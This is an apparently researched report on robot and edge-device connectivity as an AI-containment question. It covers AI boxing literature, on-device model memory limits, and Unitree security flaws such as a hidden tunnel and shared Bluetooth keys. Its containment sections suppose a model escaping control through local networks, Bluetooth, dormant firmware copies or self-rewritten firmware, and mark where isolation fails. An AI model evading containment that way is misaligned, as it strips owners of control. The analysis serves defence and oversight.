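# Network Connectivity of Robots and Edge AI Devices as a Containment Question

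## How robots and edge devices connect, and what containing a model in one would mean

An edge device does at least some of its computing locally rather than in a data centre. Security cameras, routers, television boxes, robot vacuums and humanoid robots are all examples. Some have an embedded model, an AI model whose weights are stored and run on the device. Others are tethered devices, which rely on AI running on remote servers and lose those abilities when the connection drops. Many devices run some of their AI locally and some remotely.

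Nearly all robots and edge devices keep some outside connection, because owners want a phone app and makers want diagnostics and a way to send out repairs. These connections determine how far a security problem can spread. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) names credentials, cloud services and update channels as the likely targets for attackers. The connections also limit what a capable model inside a device could affect if it began to act against its owner's wishes. The containment question is whether people can tighten those limits from outside, through the network and the software, without trusting the model.

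### A home robot's first day

The robot described here is a composite of three machines that researchers have built or taken apart. Two are made by the Chinese company Unitree: the Go2, a robot dog, and the G1, a humanoid. The third is Blossom, a tabletop robot costing about $400 that a university group put in people's homes.

A new robot usually has no keyboard for entering a Wi-Fi password, so the owner's phone finds it by Bluetooth, a radio link with a range of some metres, and the app sends it the home network's name and password. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this set-up on the Go2 and a further step in which the maker's cloud binds the robot to an owner's account. Blossom didn't need the Bluetooth step because Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, loaded each participant's Wi-Fi details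 beforehand. The robot joined the network when somebody switched it on.

The robot now shares a network with the household's laptops and printer. Home routers normally refuse connections that start from outside, so makers have the robot open the connection. In DART, the Blossom robot opens an encrypted link to a message broker, a cloud server that passes messages between devices, apps and whoever runs the service. The broker files each message under a named topic. When a participant starts an exercise, the web application publishes a command to that robot's topic. The robot, which subscribes to the topic, works out the motor movements locally and publishes a reply to report whether it finished or failed. The application never needs the robot's address inside the home, and nobody has to change the firewall.

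That last convenience matters a good deal for containment, because a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop one that the robot opened itself. In this design, rules at the broker separate one household's robot from another's. DART gives each robot its own credentials, which are valid only for the topics it needs and which the operators can revoke. Later cases show how much can go wrong at a broker without such rules.

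Suppose the owner wants to watch the robot's camera feed from work. Brokers are built for short messages and handle video badly, so the Go2 and the G1 use WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in a web browser. One server helps the phone and the robot find each other. They then exchange data directly if their networks allow it, or through a relay server if not. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), which describes dismantling a G1 and mapping its software, lists both the connection and relay functions among the robot's cloud services. On the Go2, the same link also carries live control commands, so a person with access to the video stream may be able to steer the robot.

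Meanwhile, the robot is sending its maker telemetry, which is data about its own state and surroundings. The G1 kept lasting connections to outside servers, and Mayoral-Vilches found that it sent audio, images, spatial data and motor readings without notifying the user.

A firmware update arrives overnight. Firmware is the software stored on the device that starts it and runs its hardware, and an over-the-air update lets the maker replace it through the network. The G1 starts its update services in the first group, alongside the network set-up and before anything that moves a limb. Presumably this order is meant to let a robot with broken walking software still download a repair. It also gives the maker a route into the robot before most of its software is running.

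A robot's behaviour can change without a firmware update. Blossom's exercises were stored in the web application, where the researchers could rewrite them mid-study without changing anything on the robots, and its conversation came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ran remotely. If OpenAI had altered that model, Blossom would have spoken differently, and checking the robot's own software would not have revealed the change.

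### The computers inside, and the bus between them

Mayoral-Vilches calls robots "networks of networks", and this is fairly literal. A humanoid usually contains more than one computer. The G1 has two. AgiBot's *On-board Computer* lists three in the X2 Ultra, the humanoid made by this other Chinese company: one for motion control, one for interaction with people and one for developers. For safety reasons, AgiBot forbids developers to build or run their own programs on the motion-control computer. In the Go2, a small network switch inside the body connects the more powerful computing module to the laser scanner the robot uses to navigate.

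An internal message bus connects these computers and the programs on each of them. Unitree uses DDS (Data Distribution Service), which also underlies ROS 2, a common open-source toolkit for building robots. DDS resembles the cloud broker but has no central server. A sensor program publishes readings, another program subscribes to them and publishes an estimate of the robot's posture, and the motion controller uses that estimate to drive the motors. Mayoral-Vilches counted 22 services on the G1, including the motion controller, a voice service, a chat program with its own remote connection, and "bridges" that join the robot's internal traffic to WebRTC and ROS 2.

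The bridges matter for containment because they connect the robot's internal bus to outside networks. Unless the bus authenticates its publishers, a program with access to it may be able to send commands to the motors, and a program with access to a bridge may be able to do so from another building. A model that only chats doesn't need access to the motors, but a vision-language-action model does, because it takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements.

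Robots differ just as much in where their models run. Blossom's Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist board, handles motors and sound, while remote servers handle language. 1X's *NEO*, a humanoid for the home, has an Nvidia Jetson Thor computer in its body, which 1X chose so that it could run large neural networks on the robot itself. Cutting the network therefore stops Blossom from conversing but leaves at least part of NEO's AI running.

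### Four channels of reach

A device's reach is everything that the device, or the model on it, can affect. It can affect things through four channels, and the home router, the obvious place to put a barrier, covers some of them better than others.

| Channel | What it includes | What a home router can see |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers | Broker, telemetry, updates, AI in a data centre | Traffic over the home network, mostly encrypted; nothing that uses the robot's own mobile link |
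| Local network | Laptops, cameras and printers in the same home | Often passes through the router, which seldom inspects it |
| Short-range radio | Bluetooth, ultra-wideband | Nothing |
| Physical action | Moving, lifting, pressing, speaking aloud | Nothing |

The router is a good place to observe the first channel. *IoTAthena* (2021), which presents a method for inferring what household devices are doing from their traffic, collected all its data there. The router could capture packets from a user's commands, from automatic actions such as a smart lock locking itself, and from background tasks such as checks for new firmware. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its timing, size or destination. The router misses some commands, though, because the paper notes that a person near the lock can operate it over Bluetooth or ultra-wideband without using the Wi-Fi.

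NEO's specification lists 5G alongside Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and the Go2's hardware includes a 4G module. If the cellular link is active, the robot can still reach the internet after its owner blocks it at the router.

Short-range radio works without the internet, so unplugging a router does not protect a robot from attacks that use it. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes demonstrations at a security event in Shanghai in which a wireless attack on one robot could spread to others nearby, including robots that nobody was using.

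Unlike cameras and television boxes, robots can act physically on their surroundings. 1X says its NEO robot can lift up to 154 pounds (70 kg) and carry up to 55 pounds (25 kg), and the robot plugs itself in to charge. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres a second has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to injure someone severely. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, credits NEO with touch-sensitive hands and fine control of force, but judges that it needs more reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. A human operator can make up for that lack of autonomy. NEO's owner can pilot it from anywhere through a phone and a virtual-reality headset, and 1X's staff can guide it at scheduled times. At present, then, a robot can probably do the most physically when its remote connection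 is also open.

Cutting a robot's communication link is a safety measure only if the robot can stop safely without it. Sabouri points out that a 50-millisecond communication delay can make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs.

### Where the idea of containment comes from

Containment here means limiting what a system can reach in ways that do not depend on its good behaviour. For example, a model is contained with respect to an outside server if it has no network route to that server, but not if it merely declines to contact it.

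The idea of containing an AI is older than these devices. Under the name "AI boxing", philosophers and computer scientists asked whether people could study a machine more intelligent than themselves while keeping it shut in. David Chalmers wrote in 2010 of a "leakproof" singularity. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined a "confinement problem" and proposed a protocol, which he expected to delay harm more than rule it out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an AI that could act on the world only by answering questions. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) is the fullest engineering treatment, and it uses boxing, confinement and containment to mean the same thing. It describes a laboratory testing a system that may try to falsify its tests, acquire resources, break into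 other computers and leave dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices. Containment, in this paper, means the barriers that prevent such actions.

They agreed with their critics that containment is not a long-term solution, but saw it as a way to gain time to test a system and give it better foundations. They also sorted measures by how burdensome they are. "Light" containment, such as firewalls and software sandboxes, is easy enough that people will use it but unlikely to hold a superintelligence. "Heavy" containment might mean a machine that can answer only a few yes-or-no questions. They considered disconnecting a system from the network insufficient, since it could still tamper with its monitors or its own hardware.

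Others thought containment was hopeless. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a sceptical survey, quotes Chalmers's view that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", because a box that lets nothing out is useless to its owners. A home robot is an extreme case, because closing its physical channel completely would stop it from doing its job.

The most formal objection is a theorem in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which shows that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. If such a procedure existed, it could be applied to a program that first runs a second program to its end and then does harm. The verdict would reveal whether the second program ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine that for every program. Even the sceptical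 survey acknowledges that the theorem holds "only for arbitrary programs". The theorem also settles little about network containment, because a router can drop every packet from a robot without judging whether the robot's program is harmful.

Babcock and colleagues examined the major virtualisation and sandboxing products of their day and found that every one had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. Containment is also harder in a home than in the laboratory they had in mind, because the device arrives connected, its owner has no training in containment, and the manufacturer keeps access to it.

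### Three parties and three controls

An outside attacker, the manufacturer, or the model itself might misuse a device. Most security advice is about outside attackers, and the measures that keep them out often do not contain the model.

Fortune (2026) reported that Sammy Azdoufal gained access to thousands of robot vacuums through their maker's cloud. Proper rules at the broker about which account may command which machine stop that kind of intrusion by an outsider. They do not constrain the manufacturer, which runs the broker and writes the rules. Sabouri recounts that Unitree's robots were found in 2025 to have kept a standing connection to the company's servers, a potential back door that operators did not know about. An owner could close a path like that by blocking the robot's internet access. The same block would do much less to contain a model embedded in the robot, which could still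 use the local network and Bluetooth, and could still walk.

Signature checks protect a robot's software from outsiders but do less to contain a model inside it. The security tests in *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) included a window-cleaning robot whose update service neither authenticated the sender nor checked for a valid signature, so an outsider able to reach it could have replaced the robot's software. A signature check would have prevented this, but it would not restrain the manufacturer, who holds the signing key, or a model that came as part of the signed software, which passes the check at every start-up whatever it does afterwards. Signing could, however, keep a model from rewriting the firmware to survive a reset, which is close to what Babcock and colleagues feared.

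The cases that follow test three controls. Isolation restricts the device's connections by cutting it off entirely, permitting only named connections (an allow-list), or separating it from the other machines in the house (network segmentation). Signing makes the device refuse software that lacks a valid signature. Update control determines who may decide whether and when new software is installed. It is separate from signing because a genuine update can still be unwelcome. Update control can also conflict with the other aims, since an owner who refuses all updates blocks security fixes along with the maker's unwanted changes.

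Nearly all the evidence concerns outsiders and makers, and even that is thin in places. Of the 130 or so works that Sabouri gathered on the security of four-legged robots, only 15 counted as peer-reviewed evidence from such robots; most of the rest came from drones, cars and industrial machines. As late as September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches cited a review reporting that nobody had publicly documented a major attack on a humanoid robot. There is even less evidence about the third party, a model that uses its own device's connections for purposes its owner never approved. Most conclusions about it are inferences from how these barriers have held up against people.

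## What a robot can do with the network cut: Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 and Moxie

Some robots can do almost nothing once they lose their connection. Moxie, a talking robot for children, depended so heavily on its maker's servers that the maker's closure in late 2024 threatened to disable every unit it had sold. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a model that Google DeepMind released to selected testers in July 2026, runs on the robot and can control the robot's arms without a connection. Most devices fall between these two, and their position depends largely on how much memory they have and how fast it is.

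### Moxie without its servers

Moxie, a robot for children aged 5 to 10, went on sale in 2020. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes it as 15 inches tall, with an animated face, and says it told jokes, played Simon Says and held long conversations using a large language model in the cloud. It cost $799. In December 2024 its maker, the start-up Embodied, told customers it was closing because an investor had pulled out. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), Embodied expected the robots to stop working within days and offered no refunds.

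Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that Moxie would lose all its interactive and learning functions, and that the cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". Yet IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* had reported that 90 percent of the processing took place on the robot. Both statements may have been true. Following a child's face and animating an expression take a lot of computation every second, whereas conversation, the main purpose of the product, involves sending a fairly small amount of data to a server and getting a reply. (Embodied may also have moved more work to the cloud after the launch, when large language models became available.) The share of computing that a device does locally is therefore a poor guide to what it can do without a network.

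Later that month Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, announced a rescue plan, according to Slashdot's *Startup Set To Brick $800 Kids Robot Is Trying To Open Source* (2024), which quotes Ars Technica. The company's engineers were writing OpenMoxie, a server program that owners could run on a home computer. Each robot first needed one more over-the-air update to work with the new server, and only Embodied's servers could deliver it. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, the letter that announced the finished program in January 2025, gave 30 January as the latest date for the cloud shutdown. Any Moxie that had not installed the update by then would stop working, and Embodied had no support staff left to help.

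Moxie still depends on the internet when it uses OpenMoxie. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a published copy of the project, describes a hub that includes its own message broker and runs on a PC, a Mac or a Raspberry Pi on the same Wi-Fi network as the robot. The daily missions and reading exercises work, though some newer activities are missing. The household now runs the hub that connects the robot to the AI, but the AI is still remote, and the hub needs a paid OpenAI account to recognise speech and hold a conversation.

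That change still helps with containment. A Moxie that connects only to a hub in the home has no evident need for its own internet connection, so an owner could block the robot at the router and let only the hub connect outward. The owner would then control the one computer that all the conversations pass through.

The remaining remote part has since become replaceable too, at least on another robot. Reachy Mini is a small desktop robot whose conversation app used to send audio to a server. *Reachy Mini goes fully local* (2026), from the AI company Hugging Face, explains how to run speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis on the owner's computer. It recommends a small version of Gemma 4, from Google's family of openly available models, as the language model. Once the owner has downloaded everything, no audio needs to leave the home.

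### A model that only moves

Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model's official description, lists three inputs: text such as an instruction, images such as the robot's view of its surroundings, and numbers that describe the state of the robot's body. The model outputs only numbers that specify the robot's actions. Google DeepMind combined techniques from an earlier robot model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, with versions of Gemma small enough for local devices. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents it as a model for robots that must work without internet access or can't tolerate network delays.

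The main improvement over the first version is that it adapts more readily to unfamiliar robot bodies. Google DeepMind tested both versions on robots introduced only in the last phase of training, and varied the average hours of training per task. On the SO101, an inexpensive small arm, version 2's success rate rose from 6.7% with the least training to 53.3% with the most, while version 1's rose from 0% to 6.7%. On a robot from the company Dexmate, version 2 rose from 24.4% to 75.6% and version 1 from 13.3% to 33.3%. Parada says adapting to a new two-armed robot usually takes fewer than 200 examples and a few hours.

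These are large gains, but even in the best result the model fails about one attempt in four. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that the model has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training data and with robots that have many joints. It tested the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and treats the risks of walking and whole-body control as outside the model's scope. The larger Gemini Robotics 2 can control whole humanoids. When told to put a watering can in a bin on a low shelf, it had the humanoid Apollo 2 fetch the can, walk to the shelf and put the can in the bin.

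Only a group of trusted testers can use the on-device model. This restriction matters more for an on-device model than for a remote one. A company can withdraw a remote model from everyone at once by shutting down a server, but it has no equally simple way to withdraw weights already stored on robots it cannot contact.

Google DeepMind counts the lack of text output as a safety feature, since a model that produces only movements cannot write harmful instructions. Such a model also cannot compose an email or a network request unless it types on a keyboard with the robot's fingers or another program on the robot converts its numerical output into something other than movement. This limit contains the model only as far as the robot's other software and the objects within its grasp allow.

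It also makes the model rather limited on its own. Google's design gives conversation and planning to a second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning"). According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), this model builds on the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash, takes in text, images, video and audio, and outputs text. Developers reach it through Google's online services. As Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it breaks a request into steps, gives each step to a movement model, and watches the video to judge whether the step succeeded before trying again or moving on. It can also look things up with Google Search and coordinate several robots. Its accuracy is still uneven. It located the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy, but sorted video frames into five stages of progress correctly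 only 57.4% of the time.

If a robot using this pair lost its connection, it could presumably still follow an instruction such as picking up a cup, as long as a person or a simpler onboard program supplied it. It could no longer discuss what the owner wanted, work through a job lasting several minutes, or notice that an earlier step had gone wrong.

If the robot's planner runs in a data centre, cutting the network also removes a safety check along with the outside access. Google DeepMind recommends pairing movement models with a reasoning model that can recognise when an action is unsafe in context, and Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume only when the area was clear. The robot would still have its low-level controllers, which avoid collisions and limit force, and any safety hardware. Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on ER 2 for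 safety-critical work, so a sensible operator would have these local protections anyway. An operator who wants an isolated robot could also run a smaller planner on board, if the robot's computer can hold one.

### Memory, and how fast a robot can read it

A model's weights are numbers, and its size in memory follows from how many there are and how many bits each one takes up:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

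Developers often train models with 16 bits per weight and then compress them to about 4. This step, called quantisation, usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits.

The main computer in the Unitree G1 humanoid has 8 GB of memory, according to *Cybersecurity AI*. The smaller model's weights would fit, leaving 4.5 GB for everything else the robot does. The larger model's weights would need more than 60 times the G1's memory. Research versions of the G1 carry an additional Nvidia computer, but the language model often still runs elsewhere. In the experiments in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), the extra computer handled perception and control, while three of the four language models ran as cloud services and the fourth ran on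 a consumer graphics card.

Nvidia's Jetson boards are common in more expensive robots. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for the Orin Nano, AGX Orin and AGX Thor. The specifications for the T3000, a smaller Thor module due in early 2027, come from a later Nvidia announcement. For comparison, the table includes the B100, a data-centre chip, with figures from *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns are simple calculations from the specifications.

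| Computer | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Parameters that would fill it at 4 bits | Speed ceiling for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 16 billion | 29 tokens/s |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 204.8 GB/s | 128 billion | 59 tokens/s |
| Jetson T3000 | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | 64 billion | 78 tokens/s |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 256 billion | 78 tokens/s |
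| B100 (data centre) | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 384 billion | about 2,300 tokens/s |

In practice, the largest usable model is smaller than the figure in the fourth column, because the operating system, the camera software and the model's record of the current conversation also need memory. A trillion-parameter model would need about four Thor boards for its weights alone.

The last column depends on bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the processor has to read nearly all the weights again, because they are far too large to keep in the chip's small, fast memory. The maximum speed for a single conversation is therefore roughly the bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. On a Thor that is 273 ÷ 3.5, or 78 tokens a second. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would reach about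 8, and a trillion-parameter model would take nearly two seconds per token, even if it fitted in memory.

Engineers can relax this limit by answering several requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) reports that the Thor reaches 12.6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model while handling up to eight requests at once. Engineers can also use a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Maheshwari lists 226 tokens a second for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and 79 for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of them. The board still has to store every weight, so for very large mixture-of-experts models, memory capacity is a harder limit than the speed of reading the weights.

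Robot movement models are subject to the same constraint, though less uniformly. Jiang and colleagues estimate the time for each operation in a model as whichever is longer, the arithmetic or the memory traffic:

time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

Adding up the operations then gives a best-case speed, and one well-tuned implementation reached 73 to 83% of it. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) applies the same method to one robot model on two machines, the Thor and a desktop graphics card. The Thor has slightly more computing power (250 against 210 trillion operations a second) but less than a sixth of the bandwidth. The estimated minimum time is 340 milliseconds on the Thor and 108 on the desktop card.

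However, size alone does not predict a movement model's speed. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured 18 open models with 0.45 to 8 billion parameters on a Thor, and found that the number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in speed. The time to produce a batch of actions ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. GR00T N1.7 was 53 times as fast as VLA-0, a model of similar size, because VLA-0 writes out its movements as 208 separate tokens, while GR00T refines a whole batch of movements in a few steps. Without optional optimisations, ten of the 19 configurations tested could keep up with a simulated robot that performs 20 actions a second. With compressed weights and better software, GR00T ran 2.6 times as fast and another model, π0.5, ran 7.2 times as fast.

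Robots can already run fast movement models on board, but deliberation takes longer. In the two models that reason in words before they act, the reasoning took up about 91% of the time.

### A language model on an isolated Raspberry Pi

A Thor is an expensive computer for a home appliance. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested a cheaper one, a Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 GB of memory and no graphics processor that the models could use. They confined the models, the search software and the test program to a part of the operating system with no network connection except to itself, and confirmed that a request to the outside failed. This shows that the system could work offline, but not that the barrier would withstand a program trying to get out, since the isolation was a software setting on a machine that still had its network hardware.

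The device held 950 passages from Wikipedia, delivered in a signed data package. For each question, the software retrieved the three most relevant passages, and a model had to answer from them or decline. Of the 300 questions, 100 could be answered from the passages, 100 were related to the passages' subjects but could not be answered from the passage they were written for, and 100 were about articles the researchers had left out. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available family from 2024, all compressed to 4 bits.

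| Result | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contained the right phrase | 27% | 75% | 75% |
| Answer passed a stricter measure | 17% | 31% | 74% |
| Median time per question | 10 s | 22 s | 50 s |
| Writing speed | 11.1 tokens/s | 5.6 tokens/s | 2.6 tokens/s |
| Estimated energy per question | 77 J | 174 J | 399 J |

The stricter measure penalises extra words, and the 3-billion-parameter model often included the right phrase in a longer answer (a median of 12 tokens), while the 7-billion-parameter model tended to give the phrase alone. The smallest model often failed to answer, and for 30% of the questions it printed a citation with no text. All three models declined at least 91% of the questions about missing articles. They did worse on questions that looked answerable but weren't, and even the largest model declined only 71% of these.

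The speeds illustrate the memory bandwidth limit. The 7-billion-parameter model processed its prompt at 11 tokens a second but wrote at only 2.6. Each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic, whether read or written. Writing is slower because the processor has to reread the weights for every token, while it can process many prompt tokens each time it reads them. The prompt still took most of the time, because its three passages of text were far longer than the short answer.

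Memory use was well above what the formula gives. The 7-billion-parameter model's server occupied about 9.3 GB after its first question and up to 14.6 GB later, compared with 3.5 GB for the weights. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis had left a cache enabled, which may account for some of the growth, and a set-up designed to save memory would need less. As configured, the model would not have fitted on a G1's main computer.

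The test covered one device and one family of models, and used questions about encyclopaedia articles. It did not include planning, tool use or control of a machine, so the results cannot establish what an isolated model could accomplish against its owner's wishes. They do show that a usable language model can keep running after a network cut on a board that draws about 8 watts. Slowness by itself is not much of a barrier either. Fifty seconds is too long to wait for an answer in conversation, but a device writing continuously at 2.6 tokens a second would produce about 225,000 tokens a day.

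### Where isolation stops removing the model

Disconnecting a device with very little memory removes its AI completely. Rüb and Gerhards (2026), in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*, point out that the microcontrollers in simple sensors and appliances typically have less than 512 kilobytes of working memory, too little for a billion-parameter model at any useful precision. Such a device can act as an interface to a model in the cloud, with a delay of 100 to 500 milliseconds per exchange. Rüb and Gerhards describe a fixed local program that takes over when the link fails. The owner of such a device does not have to trust the remote model, because the model cannot act through the device without the link. An outsider on the same Wi-Fi may still be able to attack the firmware.

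When a robot runs an embedded model, cutting the network removes the maker's access, including telemetry and updates, and any larger model the embedded one relied on, but the model that controls the robot's movements keeps running. The effect also depends on which connection the owner cuts. Blocking internet traffic would not separate a Reachy Mini from its language model, which is on a laptop in the same house. A robot with modest memory could likewise use a more capable model on a nearby desktop computer, and only network segmentation or switching off the robot's Wi-Fi would separate the two.

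Smaller models are moving more devices into this second group. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a movement model that runs 32 times a second in less than 1 GB of graphics memory, although on a powerful desktop card. NVIDIA now offers Cosmos 3 Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model that can generate robot actions on a Thor, and plans a Thor module with 16 GB of memory for cheaper machines. It also reports that the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots have trimmed their software by up to 15 GB and moved to boards with half the memory. High memory prices work against this trend, because manufacturers may put no more memory in cheap devices than they have to.

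A trillion-parameter model is still far too big for any robot computer in the table, so cutting the network separates a robot from a model of that size. The small models that run on the robot itself keep improving, and an owner may not know that one is there. A robot that needs a server for conversation today could receive its own language model in an over-the-air update, if it has enough free memory, and blocking its network access would then leave more of its AI running.

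## Unitree's robots, 2025 to 2026: remote access, telemetry and Bluetooth

Blocking a robot at the home router cuts it off from its maker but does not affect its Bluetooth radio. Researchers have found serious flaws in both connections on Unitree's robots. They have also studied Unitree more closely than most of its rivals because its robots are affordable and easy to buy, as Mayoral-Vilches explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The length of the list below is therefore poor evidence that other makers' robots are safer.

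| Published | Robots | Route into or out of the robot | Would cutting the robot's internet access have closed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Go1 robot dog | Hidden remote-access service | Yes |
| September 2025 | Go2 and B2 robot dogs; G1, H1 and R1 humanoids | Bluetooth set-up | No |
| September 2025 | G1 | Telemetry to Unitree | Yes |
| December 2025 | G1 | Unitree's cloud management service | Yes |
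| February 2026 | Go2 | Local network; phone app | No |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU, the research version | Local network; Bluetooth, with a key from Unitree's cloud | No |

### The Go1's undocumented tunnel

The Go1, a robot dog that Unitree released in 2021, came with an undocumented program that started whenever the robot did. If an internet connection was available, the program opened a tunnel, a private link through which a distant computer can reach a machine behind a router. The tunnels ran through CloudSail, another company's service for managing industrial equipment remotely. Two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, published the discovery in March 2025. The formal advisory, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), came from AHA!, a hackers' group that can assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

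One key opened the tunnels to every connected Go1. With it, Makris and Finisterre could list the robots, connect to any that were online and watch their cameras without logging in. They confirmed this on each other's robots, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Full control also required the password to the robot's onboard computer, but every Go1 shipped with the same password, and many owners presumably never changed it. An intruder could also use the tunnel to reach the building's network, with the same access as the robot.

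Few robots were at risk when the news broke. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that the researchers counted 1,919 robots that had connected to the service at some point, two of which were still active. Most of the connections came from China, but CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* lists MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo among the networks abroad. Outsiders could have entered any of those networks through its robot while the robot was online.

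Unitree did not tie each Go1's tunnel to the robot's owner, and it did not ask owners whether they wanted a tunnel. Makris and Finisterre argued that this choice "should always remain with the user, not the manufacturer".

People disagreed about whether Unitree had meant to spy. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the US House committee on China, called it an intentional breach of national security. Makris was less sure, and told Axios that it could have been "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". In its reply, which appears in full in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called the problem a vulnerability and denied that it was a backdoor. The company said that hackers had illegally obtained a key held by the tunnel provider, that the service existed to demonstrate remote control, and that the Go1 stays offline unless its owner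 connects it. It also argued that it had hidden nothing, since any owner could log in with the default password and see the files.

That last argument is weak. Few owners inspect the file system of a robot dog, and the shared password that made the files visible also made the robot easier to take over. An unfinished Unitree web page for the tunnel service is better evidence of an innocent explanation, because it suggests that the company had once planned to sell remote access openly. The motive makes little difference for containment, because Unitree and anyone else with the key had the same access either way.

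Makris and Finisterre first raised their suspicion with Unitree on Twitter in December 2023. After they published in March 2025, the company revoked the key within about three days and shut the service down on 29 March. AHA! still advised owners to disable the program on the robot, because a new key from the manufacturer would reopen the tunnel. Owners who do this can check that the program is gone and don't have to rely on Unitree to keep the service off.

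Cutting the Go1's internet access would have closed this route, but a firewall that blocks only incoming connections would not have helped. Network segmentation would have stopped a stranger from reaching the laptops through the robot, but not from watching through its camera.

### One set of keys for every robot

Unitree said that its newer robots had never used the Go1's tunnel, but those robots had a flaw in the Bluetooth link that a phone uses to send Wi-Fi details to a new robot. Makris and Finisterre published the flaw in September 2025 under the name UniPwn. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. *Cybersecurity AI*, a short paper on the G1 that Makris and Finisterre wrote with Mayoral-Vilches, also lists the R1 humanoid as affected.

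The link was encrypted, but every robot had the same built-in keys, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could communicate with all the others. (Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, has separate keys for each unit, according to Sabouri.) The robot did not check the network details it received, and it acted on them with root access, meaning full control of its operating system. A stranger within Bluetooth range could therefore take it over. The published demonstration only restarted a robot, but Makris warned that an intruder could also install a program that sent out data and blocked the usual repair, which is for the owner to install new firmware.

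Unitree handled the vulnerability report badly. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the company was first contacted on 14 May 2025 and said on 20 July that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July. They published on 20 September, when every current Go2, B2, G1 and H1 was still exposed. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

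Blocking internet access would not have protected against this flaw, because the attack passed directly between Bluetooth radios. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. Disabling Bluetooth took more than changing a setting. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he said.

A robotics researcher at ZHAW, a Swiss university, said the flaw did not affect his group's Unitree robot because the group did not use Bluetooth. That is true if the radio was off. Leaving Bluetooth on but unused would not be enough, at least on a G1, because Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 starts its Bluetooth service at every boot, before the program that controls its movements. A robot in a locked laboratory is also in less danger than one used in public. Makris was worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing,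 and said the force had ignored his attempts to warn it.

### What the G1 sends to Unitree

In the same month, Mayoral-Vilches published his measurements of the G1's telemetry. The abstract of his report includes sound and pictures among the data the robot sends out, and the abstract of the short paper describes "multi-modal sensor" data leaving the robot every 300 seconds. The evidence in both papers supports a narrower claim than their abstracts make.

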